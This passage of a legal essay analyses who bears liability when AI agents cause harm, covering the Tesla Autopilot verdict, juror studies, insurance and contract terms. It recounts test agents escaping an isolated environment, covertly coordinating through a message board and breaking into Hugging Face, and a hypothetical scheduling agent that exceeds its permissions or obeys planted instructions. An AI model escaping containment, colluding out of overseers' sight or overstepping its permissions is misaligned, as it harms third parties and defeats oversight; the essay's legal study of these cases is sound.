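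In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that this was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

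McGee's 67% share of the losses comes to about $86.4 million. He was not a defendant and will not pay it, Reuters (2025) reported, though the plaintiffs had settled with him earlier. Florida lets jurors assign fault to someone who is not a party, and it has largely abolished joint and several liability, under which Tesla could have owed the full $129 million in compensation. Since a 2023 change in Florida law, a user with 67% of the fault who sued over his own injuries would get nothing.

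Tesla's 33% share may also affect the punitive damages. The company says a pre-trial agreement limits them to three times its share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to about $172 million, according to Michigan Public (2025). The plaintiffs say the multiple applies to all $129 million of the compensatory damages, which would make the limit $387 million, well above the punitive award.

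Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the appeal as pending (*Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026). Outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that the law bars punitive damages, partly because McGee was mainly at fault (WLF, 2026). Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

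The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups argue in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car available in 2019 could have prevented the consequences of such recklessness. They warn that manufacturers will drop useful safety features if adding one makes them liable for leaving out others. The plaintiffs' experts partly answered these arguments by testifying that Cadillac's Super Cruise already would not operate on unsuitable roads. But blocking Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from dropping his phone, so causation remains a real question.

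Driver assistance resembles a long-horizon agent in some ways. Tesla could see that a customer kept ignoring its safeguards, as a developer that hosts an agent may be able to see that a deployer keeps turning off approval requirements. Tesla could also have restricted where Autopilot worked, as a developer can restrict what an agent may change. People also watch both kinds of system less carefully when they usually perform well.

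But McGee's 67% share is a poor guide to the landlord's. McGee had a legal duty to watch the road continuously, and in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash. Nobody can reasonably expect a landlord to watch a boiler agent that closely, so a jury should look for his fault mainly in how he delegated the task. *Benavides* also had no separate deployer, so the verdict doesn't show how to divide a loss between the company that built an agent and the company that deployed it.

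### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

A new Colorado statute addresses how liable parties divide the loss, but only for discrimination claims. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarizes the act, which the governor signed on May 14, 2026. The act covers software that uses personal data to help make decisions about people's access to things like jobs, housing, loans and health care. Most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

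Colorado's § 6-1-1707 requires courts to allocate fault among developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The section does not create joint and several liability, but leaves it in place where existing law permits it. It also does not let a court assign part of the liability to the person who suffered discrimination unless existing law does.

A developer is liable under the section only to the extent that the deployer used the software in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Suppose a property company buys an agent to schedule repairs but uses it to rank rental applicants, and the agent unlawfully rejects disabled people. The developer would owe nothing under this section unless it had, for example, advertised or configured the agent to rank applicants.

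This section of the Colorado act favors developers more than ordinary product law does, since under ordinary product law a foreseeable misuse often does not excuse the maker. Under the Colorado section, the deployer alone is liable for even common and predictable misuse, so a developer has some reason to describe its product's purposes narrowly. The section would not apply to the tenant's illness.

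### How jurors might divide the blame

Jurors assign each party a percentage of the fault, and legal rules convert those percentages into damages. An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, published in November 2026, tested whether blaming the AI system itself would reduce what victims receive. They recruited 199 Americans online, taught them a simplified version of legal fault, and gave each participant two of four stories about unintended harm. In one story, an AI system deleted business data without asking, and the victim, who managed the server, had ignored two emails recommending backups.

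The participants divided fault three times. At first they could assign it to the victim, the AI system, its deployer and its user. After the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person, they divided the fault among the other three. Finally, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into payments, and divided the fault again while a calculator displayed the amounts.

Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault in at least one. Counting each answer separately, participants gave it some fault in 97 of 389 answers (25%). They did so in nearly 40% of answers for the two stories in which the deployer had helped to cause the harm, but in only 10% to 16% for the others.

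Three participants who began with identical answers reassigned the AI's share in quite different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant P167, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant P099, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant P033, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

P167 moved all the AI's fault to the deployer, and P099 increased everyone's share in proportion. P033 more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the deployer's. Under comparative fault, that change would cost the victim $15,000 on a $100,000 loss.

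Measured against P167's view that the deployer should absorb all the AI's fault, 71 of the 97 records (73%) shifted some blame to the victim, the user or both. Measured against P099's proportional approach, only 26 of 95 (27%) did. Two records are excluded from the second count because they had given the AI all the fault, which makes the proportional calculation impossible. The 73% figure suits anyone who thinks a deployer should answer for its agent's share of fault as an employer answers for an employee's. The 27% figure is better evidence of a distortion, because it counts only answers that changed the balance among the deployer, user and victim.

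Even that figure may be somewhat high, because some people would have changed their minds without learning that the AI could not bear fault. Everyone learned this, so there was no comparison group that simply answered twice.

The thresholds had less effect. Participants who learned about a threshold then moved a share of fault across it in 10 of 258 records, compared with 3 of 131 for those who did not. One person raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the level that triggered joint and several liability, by assuming that the company had given assurances that were not in the story. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before. Across all the rules tested, telling participants the rule raised the proportion of results favorable to the victim by about 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). No single rule had a statistically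 significant effect.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for parties that carelessly deploy or use generative AI. Under this rule, if jurors shift blame from the AI to a user with little money, the victim could collect the user's share from a careless deployer. They point out that Nevada and Oregon generally use several liability but preserve joint liability for certain environmental harms, and that the EU's new product liability directive makes liable companies jointly responsible. They concede that the proposal could burden small companies and would not help where blame moves only to the victim, which happened in 23 of the 97 records.

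The proposal is sensible for victims, but the experiment supports only part of it. The participants answered alone, from short written descriptions, without lawyers, witnesses or other jurors. Some threshold tests had little chance of finding an effect, since only 23% of the relevant records for contributory negligence began in the range where a small change could have preserved the victim's claim. The confidence interval for the 51% rule reached 15 points, so jurors might respond to that rule more than the averages suggest. The study also treated the developer and deployer as one company, on the theory that two corporations can settle their shares by contract.

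### Who seems to have caused it?

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five earlier studies of how people judge causation, rather than legal fault, when an AI system hacks bank accounts. Participants in the United Kingdom and the United States rated each party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and ability to foresee the harm. They also judged how likely the harm would have been without that party.

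The most useful comparison for agents varied how much the user had decided. The table shows average ratings from about 160 participants, who each read one version.

| What happened | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
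| The AI sought power on its own and chose hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

People blamed the user much more for deliberate misuse than for an innocent request. Their blame changed little when the AI had chosen the goal as well as the method. If jurors think like this, a user such as the landlord would gain little extra protection by proving that his agent had abandoned his goal entirely, even though Yao's framework treats such drift as a reason to excuse the user.

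In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so the AI asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack banks. Participants gave that person higher ratings for causality and blame than they had given the AI for the same choice. They also tended to blame people more than machines when both were knowingly involved.

Adding a developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the user, especially when the user's request had been innocent, but hardly affected their ratings of the AI. In one version the developer had learned in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway, and in the other it had not done the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both, although it was far from the hacking. When the request was innocent, describing the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, cut the user's causality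 rating from 51 to 25.

If a landlord is the only defendant, his lawyer could use these findings by describing the absent developer's testing in detail and explaining how many separate systems made up the agent. In a state that lets jurors assign fault to people or companies outside the lawsuit, this could reduce what the landlord pays and leave the tenant to seek the rest from them. The tenant would usually do better to sue everyone who may be liable from the start.

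However, the ratings cannot predict verdicts. Participants rated each party separately instead of dividing fault between them, so one participant could give 80 to the AI and 80 to the developer. All five studies also used the same story about a bank theft. Participants were not told what the law means by fault, whereas the mock jurors in the other experiment were. That may help explain why the average blame rating for the AI was above 70 in two versions here, while nearly two-thirds of those mock jurors assigned the AI no fault.

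### Indemnities and liability caps

Contracts can move the cost again after a jury has set the shares. In an indemnity, one company promises to cover another's liability. If the deployer has promised to indemnify the developer for injuries to tenants, the developer pays the tenant its $30,000 share and can then claim that amount from the deployer. The tenant is no worse off, because she never signed the contract and can still sue either company. But the promise is worthless to the developer if the deployer is bankrupt.

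Large AI companies also offer indemnities to their business customers, mainly against copyright claims over a model's output. An indemnity limited to copyright does not cover a deployer's liability when its agent makes somebody ill.

A liability cap limits what one party to a contract can recover from the other. OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025 capped its liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Suppose the deployer is solvent after all, pays the tenant the whole $90,000 under joint and several liability, and seeks the developer's $30,000 share. If their contract caps all claims at a year's fees, which were $6,000, the deployer may have to bear the other $24,000. Whether the cap covers a claim for contribution depends on its wording and on state law.

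Liability caps are less reliable against a customer who is physically injured. England's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops businesses from excluding or restricting liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. American law varies more, but courts are often unwilling to enforce such terms against injured consumers. A landlord who only loses money because his AI agent signed a bad energy contract is much more likely to be bound by the cap.

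Nguyen and colleagues assume that developers and deployers can negotiate who bears the risk. That is reasonable for two large corporations, but a small property-software company usually has to accept the developer's standard terms. In discrimination cases, Colorado's act voids many clauses that shift liability for a company's own conduct, but it leaves companies free to buy insurance.

### Insurance

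Whether a victim can collect a defendant's share often depends on the defendant's insurance. Many businesses have commercial general liability insurance, which ordinarily covers claims for bodily injury and property damage. If a tenant became ill because a building's hot-water tank was turned down, the landlord's policy might well cover the claim, whether a janitor or an AI agent had turned it down.

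Insurers have begun to exclude some of these risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One applies to bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. A narrower one applies only to personal and advertising injury. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, had already drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion for AI in several kinds of professional and management liability policy.

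Such wording could cause disputes about agents. A generative model wrote the command that lowered the tank to 42°C, so an insurer could argue that the illness arose from generative AI. The landlord could reply that the cause was a badly maintained water system, which his policy has always covered. He should ask his insurer about this before connecting an agent to the boilers, since the exclusions are optional and he may be able to pay to have one removed.

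Some insurers do cover AI liability. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Another startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. Insurers have few past claims to help them price these policies, and one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. A deployer therefore needs to check the policy's total limit as well as its limit for each claim, because $5 million that is ample for one sick tenant would be too little if the same mistake occurred in 400 buildings.

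## How would the tests decide two concrete cases?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it could probably prove carelessness and causation. But it might still lose the case, because its only losses seem to have been financial. The second case is hypothetical and involves a clinic's scheduling agent, the three companies behind it, and a patient who gets hurt.

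### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were supposed to work separately in isolated environments without internet access. But some that got stuck used an internal software service as a sort of message board, leaving notes there for one another. They found a way onto the internet and looked for the answers at Hugging Face.

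*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 of the agents' actions between July 9 and July 13. The agents reached five customer datasets that appeared to relate to the test, and no other customer content. They also took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that they were its own.

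The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the dates that matter most for liability:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run and its message board. On-call staff advise that they need not stop the run. |
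| July 5 | Staff find that someone has taken administrator control of the software service, and take it offline. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests after blocking the known routes. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and rebuild the message board. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to Hugging Face. |

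### Duty and the economic loss rule

American courts generally impose a duty of reasonable care on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Under the economic loss rule, they recognize no general duty to avoid carelessly causing a stranger purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not result from injury to the stranger's own body or property. The café customer with the broken wrist can claim her lost wages because they result from her injury. Her brother's employer, which lost a contract after the bus hit him, cannot sue the bus driver for the lost profit.

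In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and the company that had chartered the ship lost the use of it during the repair. The US Supreme Court rejected the charterer's claim because the propeller belonged to someone else. California's highest court applied the same idea in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), where a months-long gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes and local businesses lost customers. The court held that the businesses could not recover these losses in negligence, however foreseeable they were.

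The usual justification for the economic loss rule is that one accident can cause financial losses to an almost unlimited number of people. Proximate cause could limit those claims too, but a jury would normally have to consider them one by one, while the economic loss rule lets a judge dismiss them all before trial. Under a related rule, a buyer whose defective product damages only itself must generally rely on the contract of sale.

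One exception is that people can often recover losses from relying on careless false statements, which is essentially how the passenger in *Moffatt* won. California also makes an exception for some special relationships. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), an airport restaurant could sue a contractor whose delays hurt its business, even though the county had hired the contractor, because the work was partly for the restaurant's benefit.

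Hugging Face fits these exceptions badly. It relied on no statement from OpenAI, and OpenAI did not run its tests for Hugging Face's benefit. The losses it could claim are also mostly financial. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes rebuilding the affected servers, replacing credentials and bringing in outside forensic specialists. It also reports that the company found no tampering with the public models or datasets.

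Hugging Face's lawyers could argue that servers in need of rebuilding are damaged property. *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) would give them some support. In that case, California's highest court refused to treat unwanted emails as a trespass because they neither damaged nor impaired Intel's computers. The agents, by contrast, left servers that needed rebuilding. But trespass requires an intentional act, so Hugging Face would have to attribute the agents' intentions to OpenAI, or persuade a judge that rebuilding counts as property damage in an ordinary negligence claim.

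Hugging Face could also argue that the reason for the rule doesn't apply, because it was the target of the break-in and letting one target sue would not open the courts to everyone who lost money indirectly. This argument is good in principle, but courts usually apply the rule according to the type of loss, so a judge could well dismiss the case at this point.

### Breach

If the case continued, Hugging Face would have plenty of evidence of carelessness. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that it had deliberately left off the safeguards it uses for customers, to measure the most its models could do. That is a good reason to turn off refusals, since testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But it doesn't justify leaving off monitoring, because software that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff need not lower the agent's score. OpenAI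 already ran such monitors on many of its large training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests.

The decisions of June 27 and July 7 are probably worse for OpenAI. Its staff knew in June that agents in a hacking test were doing things nobody had authorized, but let the run continue. They restarted testing two days after discovering a serious compromise. OpenAI can reply that it had tested the isolated environment, that it closed the routes it knew about before restarting, and that the agents then got out through a previously unknown flaw. A jury might accept this as an answer to the claim that the environment was badly built, but it is a weaker answer to why OpenAI restarted the tests before anyone had worked out what the agents were doing together.

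OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know that the message board existed. Other OpenAI employees had seen it in May and June. American law generally treats what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge if it is relevant to their duties, so this claim is unlikely to help OpenAI in court.

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced its September 21 brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which presents a failure to follow basic cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson. The panel is more worried that today's training can produce agents that pursue their own goals, break safety rules on purpose and hide what they have done. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treats corporate failings as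 a technical mystery and neglects corporate liability.

Hugging Face's lawyers would have a practical reason to focus on the corporate failings. A missing monitor is a specific omission with a known fix. To win a claim based on bad training, they would have to prove what better training a careful company would have used in the spring of 2026, and experts disagree about that.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for tests like these. California's evidence code would not let Hugging Face use that change to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise hesitate to fix things after an accident. Courts are often more willing to admit a company's investigation of what went wrong, and OpenAI published a detailed one.

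### Factual cause

OpenAI's figures look very favorable to Hugging Face at first. After the incident, OpenAI found that its production setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The formula for missing safeguards, (*p*₀ − *p*₁)/*p*₀, then gives a chance of over 99% that the setup would have prevented a given agent's misconduct.

But roughly 700 agents took part, according to a lawsuit described in ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If each had been 100 times less likely to join in, about seven still would have, and one might have been enough to cause the harm. But the agents relied heavily on one another's discoveries, so seven of them might have failed. We therefore can't infer from the figure for one agent what many agents would have done together.

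OpenAI says that the monitors it was using by August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had improved its techniques with hindsight by then, so Hugging Face would have to show that the monitors available in early July would have done the same. It would also have to show that somebody would have acted on the alert. When staff received an alert on June 27, they advised that the run could continue.

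The restart is the easiest omission to connect to the harm. If OpenAI had kept its cybersecurity tests paused until it understood the message board, the agents would not have been running on July 8. OpenAI's best reply is that a reasonable pause might have lasted only a week, after which the same agents would have found the same flaw.

### The risk rule and superseding cause

Hugging Face would have little trouble showing proximate cause. The main danger of testing hacking agents in an environment they can escape is that they will break into someone else's systems. OpenAI lists unauthorized network activity among the risks its controls were meant to address, so the break-in was one of the harms that made it careless to use weak controls.

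OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", and the agents' route probably was. Under *Hughes*, the exploding-lamp case, an unforeseeable route does not matter if the kind of harm was foreseeable. The *Doughty* defense, that nobody suspected the hazard, is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June.

A court following Cardozo would also ask whether Hugging Face was a foreseeable victim. It was a more likely victim than most companies because researchers publish AI test material there. On May 13, an agent stuck on an unrelated task had searched the site using someone's exposed login token, although OpenAI's staff may not have noticed at the time.

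OpenAI could not argue that the agents' autonomy was a superseding cause, because California law no longer allows that defense. It could point to other people's mistakes, since some Hugging Face users had left login credentials on the public internet, and the agents exploited flaws in both Hugging Face's software and the outside vendor's software that OpenAI used. But hackers look for exposed credentials and unknown flaws, so a company that carelessly lets out hacking agents has to expect both.

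These mistakes could still reduce what OpenAI pays. A jury might assign Hugging Face 10% of the fault because of its own security lapses. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses, so OpenAI would owe the other 90% of those losses even if the jury also blamed the vendor.

OpenAI trained the models, set up the test environment and assigned the tasks, so it was the developer, deployer and user. It cannot argue that another company knew the missing fact or should have set the permissions. Product liability also largely does not apply, because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI had never supplied to anyone. The serious disputes would be over whether OpenAI owed a duty to prevent financial loss and whether careful staff would have restarted the tests on July 7.

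### The lawsuit over the break-in

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, later sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, 2026. Hugging Face is not a party, and the suit is quite different from the negligence claim the company might have brought. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST seeks no damages but wants the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorization. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

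LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, based partly on an alleged violation of the state's anti-hacking statute. It therefore avoids the economic loss rule, and the court may never have to decide whether OpenAI was negligent. LASST must instead address what OpenAI knew. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the related allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok. The decision of June 27 is useful evidence for LASST, but a company could know that agents are misbehaving inside its own network without knowing that they will enter someone else's.

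A private plaintiff can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it lost money or property as a result of the unfair practice. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. California's highest court accepted a similar loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' group had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. OpenAI can still argue that LASST chose to involve itself in an attack on somebody else.

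The same gap could affect LASST's use of the law against blaming an autonomous AI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the provision, which refers to AI alleged to have caused a harm "to the plaintiff". The agents harmed Hugging Face directly, but they harmed LASST only through its decision to respond.

### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Constantin reports that LASST's complaint lists attacks on Australian government websites among its reasons to expect more break-ins.

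The breach could matter to a claim by Hugging Face because it came first. If OpenAI knew in June that one of its agents had entered a government system, it could hardly call a similar intrusion in July unforeseeable. If OpenAI found out only after the July intrusion, Hugging Face would have to argue that a careful company would have noticed sooner.

A claim over the portal itself would face the same difficulty about money, but Australian courts are somewhat more flexible. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), a company supplied diseased seed potatoes to one farm, and neighboring growers lost the right to sell their healthy crops in Western Australia. The High Court of Australia allowed the growers' claim, partly because they could not protect themselves. Patients cannot protect records on a government portal either, but they would still have to prove a loss, which may be hard if the effects were minor.

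### An invented case: the clinic's scheduling agent

On a Friday, a clinic tells its scheduling agent to clear a backlog of heart-scan bookings by Monday. A software firm built the agent on another company's model and configured it for the clinic. The clinic shares a scanner with a hospital, and the software firm gave the agent permission to change every booking on it, including the hospital's. After about 600 actions, the agent runs out of free slots and cancels fourteen of the hospital's appointments. One of them was for a man with chest pains, who has a heart attack on Wednesday. Cardiologists agree that the scan would have led to treatment that would probably have prevented the attack.

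The software firm is liable. An agent that books for one clinic does not need permission to cancel another institution's appointments, and the danger of granting that permission is that the agent will use it. Factual cause is also easy to show, because the agent could not have cancelled the appointments without the permission, so no one has to estimate how a differently trained model would have behaved. The patient could also bring a design-defect claim on much the same facts, since the safer design was cheap and obvious.

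The clinic is probably not liable. Its instruction was lawful and ordinary, and it did not know about the permission. Nobody would expect a human scheduler facing the same tight deadline to cancel strangers' heart scans. The answer would change if the clinic had chosen the permission itself or told the agent to free up slots "however you can".

The model company also probably avoids liability. It could have foreseen that some agent would overstep its authority to meet a deadline, so a broad view of foreseeability helps the patient. But he still has to identify what a careful model company would have done differently and show that this would probably have saved his appointment, and nothing in these facts lets him do that.

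The hospital may bear some of the loss if its staff should have noticed fourteen cancellations over a weekend. Its failure to notice would not excuse the software firm, but under several liability it would reduce what the firm owes.

### Changing one fact at a time

| Changed fact | Model company | Software firm | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider planted instructions | Probably not liable | Liable | Probably not liable |
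| The clinic ignored two alerts | Probably not liable | Liable | Liable |
| The model company's tests had shown this behavior | Liable if it kept the results to itself | Liable | Probably not liable |
| The loss is only money | Probably not liable | Probably liable only under its contract with the clinic | Liable only under a contract with the hospital |

Suppose an outsider had emailed the clinic a fake referral containing hidden instructions for scheduling agents to cancel the hospital's bookings. The software firm would remain liable even though the outsider acted deliberately, because the risk of hijacking is one reason not to give an agent such broad permissions. The patient would have a claim against the model company only if that company had left out a protection that careful developers use and that would probably have stopped this attack.

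The harder question is how to divide the fault. If a jury could assign 90% to the outsider, a patient in a several-liability state might collect only 10% of his loss. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a man shot in a Walmart parking lot sued over its poor security, and Florida's highest court refused to let the jury assign part of the fault to the gunman. Under the Restatement, a defendant who failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is also responsible for the wrongdoer's share. Under either approach, the software firm would have to cover the outsider's share.

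In another version, the clinic's manager gets two alerts on Saturday, at actions 410 and 480, warning that the agent is trying to edit another organization's bookings. The manager reads both and does nothing until Monday. The clinic is now liable, since stopping the agent at either point would have saved the appointment. The software firm stays liable because it could have made the agent wait for an answer, and two weekend emails do not shift the whole responsibility to the clinic. If the alerts had come only after the cancellation, the patient would also have to show that the hospital could have restored his slot in time.

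Now suppose the model company had run 200 scheduling tests with tight deadlines, and its model canceled other people's bookings in three of them, or 1.5%. If the software firm's customers ran 2,000 similar jobs a month, the model company should have expected about 30 such incidents a month. It can no longer argue that the behavior was unforeseeable.

Whether the model company was careless depends on what it did with the results. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, California's highest court held that a supplier can satisfy its duty to warn by warning a buyer if it reasonably relies on that buyer to pass the warning along. A model company that told the software firm about the three failures and recommended blocking such edits could make a similar argument, and the software firm would look more careless for having ignored the recommendation. A model company that said nothing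 would probably be liable, unless the evidence showed that the software firm never read warnings and would have granted the permission anyway.

Finally, suppose nobody falls ill but the hospital loses $40,000 in scanner fees and overtime. The software firm was just as careless and the cancellations were just as foreseeable, but in most states the hospital's negligence claim would fail under the economic loss rule. The hospital might argue that the altered booking records were damaged property, but courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property.

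The hospital's best chance of compensation is its agreement with the clinic over the shared scanner. If that agreement makes the clinic responsible for bookings its software changes, the clinic would have to pay. It could then try to recover the money from the software firm under their contract, up to any liability cap. Patients who took an unpaid day off for a canceled scan would probably have no claim against any of the companies.

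## Do the tests make the right party take care?

Tort law compensates injured people and gives companies a financial reason to prevent injuries. Proximate cause weakens that incentive if it excuses a company from paying for harm it could have prevented cheaply. In theory this should happen less often than critics fear, because extra care would hardly have affected many of the harms that the tests exclude. The tests weaken the incentive more where a company can profit from not looking for a risk, or where the only party still liable has no money. Economists have worked out these incentives in some detail, but they have much less evidence that companies respond to them.

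### The cost of care and the cost of harm

The usual economic model of accidents adds the cost of care to the expected cost of harm. Let *x* be the amount a party spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of harm at that level of spending, and *D* the size of the harm. The expected harm is *p(x)D*, so a 5% yearly chance of a $10 million loss counts as $500,000 a year. Society does best when *x* + *p(x)D* is as small as possible.

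Shavell (2002) gives an example in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* in which an accident would cost 100. With no care, the chance of an accident is 15%, so the expected cost is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the chance to 10%, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and cuts it to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is best because it has the lowest total, even though high care would prevent more accidents.

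Under strict liability, a firm pays for both its care and the harm, so its costs equal society's and it chooses moderate care. Under negligence, it pays for harm only if it took too little care. American courts often use the Hand formula, named after Judge Learned Hand, to decide how much care is enough. Under the formula, leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. A firm that understands this also takes moderate care, because it owes nothing if it does.

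### The cheapest cost avoider

The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that an accident needs both an injurer and a victim. The tenant with Legionnaires' disease fell ill because an agent cooled the water, but also because she lived in the building. Both are factual causes, so factual cause cannot be used to decide who should bear the loss. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 2000) explains that this makes legal causation the conclusion of a cost comparison. A court would first work out who should have prevented the harm, and then call that party its cause.

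Suppose the boiler agent runs 400 buildings. The deployer could spend $4,000 on a rule that rejects any hot-water setting below 60°C. The landlords could instead pay a plumber $300 per building, or $120,000 in total, to fit a device that does the same thing. The developer could spend $500,000 training its model to ask before it changes any safety setting. The deployer is the cheapest avoider of Legionnaires' disease in these buildings. But the developer's training would also protect people in factories and hospitals, so the developer may be the cheapest avoider of the wider problem of agents changing safety settings without asking.

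The answer, like foreseeability, depends on how broadly one describes the harm. Calabresi's phrase can also mislead readers into thinking that only one party should act. If agents override safety settings in many industries, both the $4,000 rule and the $500,000 training could be worth the money.

### How much of the harm should count

Shavell (1980), in *An Analysis of Causation and the Scope of Liability*, asked which harms a party must pay for if it is to take the right amount of care. As Ben-Shahar sets out the answer, the party must pay for every harm that its care could have prevented. If the law leaves some of those out, the party may take too little care. Under strict liability, adding harms that care could not have prevented doesn't make the party more careful, because extra care would not reduce what it owes for them. But it may make the activity too expensive to continue.

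Deterrence supports at least one part of proximate cause, the risk rule. In *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch* (1899), a tree fell on a speeding streetcar. The tree would have missed if the car had been going slower or faster, and speeding does not make a falling tree any more likely to hit. Making streetcar companies pay for such accidents would give them no reason to slow down, so the risk rule loses almost no deterrence by excluding coincidences like this one.

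Excluding harms that care would have prevented can affect whether a developer takes care. Suppose a developer's agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a $10 million harm, and a safeguard costing $200,000 a year would cut the chance to 2%. The safeguard prevents $300,000 of expected harm a year, so the developer should buy it. Now suppose courts treat only half of such harms as proximately caused, and the safeguard works equally well against both halves.

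| Rule | Developer's yearly cost without the safeguard | Developer's yearly cost with it | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, all harm counts | $500,000 | $400,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, half counts | $250,000 | $300,000 | No |
| Negligence, half counts, careless developer pays for all of that half | $250,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, half counts, careless developer pays only for what the safeguard would have prevented | $150,000 | $200,000 | No |

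In the second row, the developer would spend $200,000 to save $150,000 in damages. Negligence does better in the third row because a developer with the safeguard is no longer careless, so it owes nothing for the harms that still happen and avoids the whole $250,000.

The fourth row follows Kahan's argument in *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule* (1989). Ben-Shahar recounts an illustration in which a stadium has a nine-foot fence but should have a ten-foot one. The owner should pay only for balls that fly over between nine and ten feet, since a proper fence would not have stopped the higher ones. This is also the ordinary rule of factual cause. The rule does no harm when the law counts every preventable loss, because the developer would then face $300,000 in damages and would buy the safeguard. But combined with too narrow a scope of liability, it leaves the developer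 with too little reason to act.

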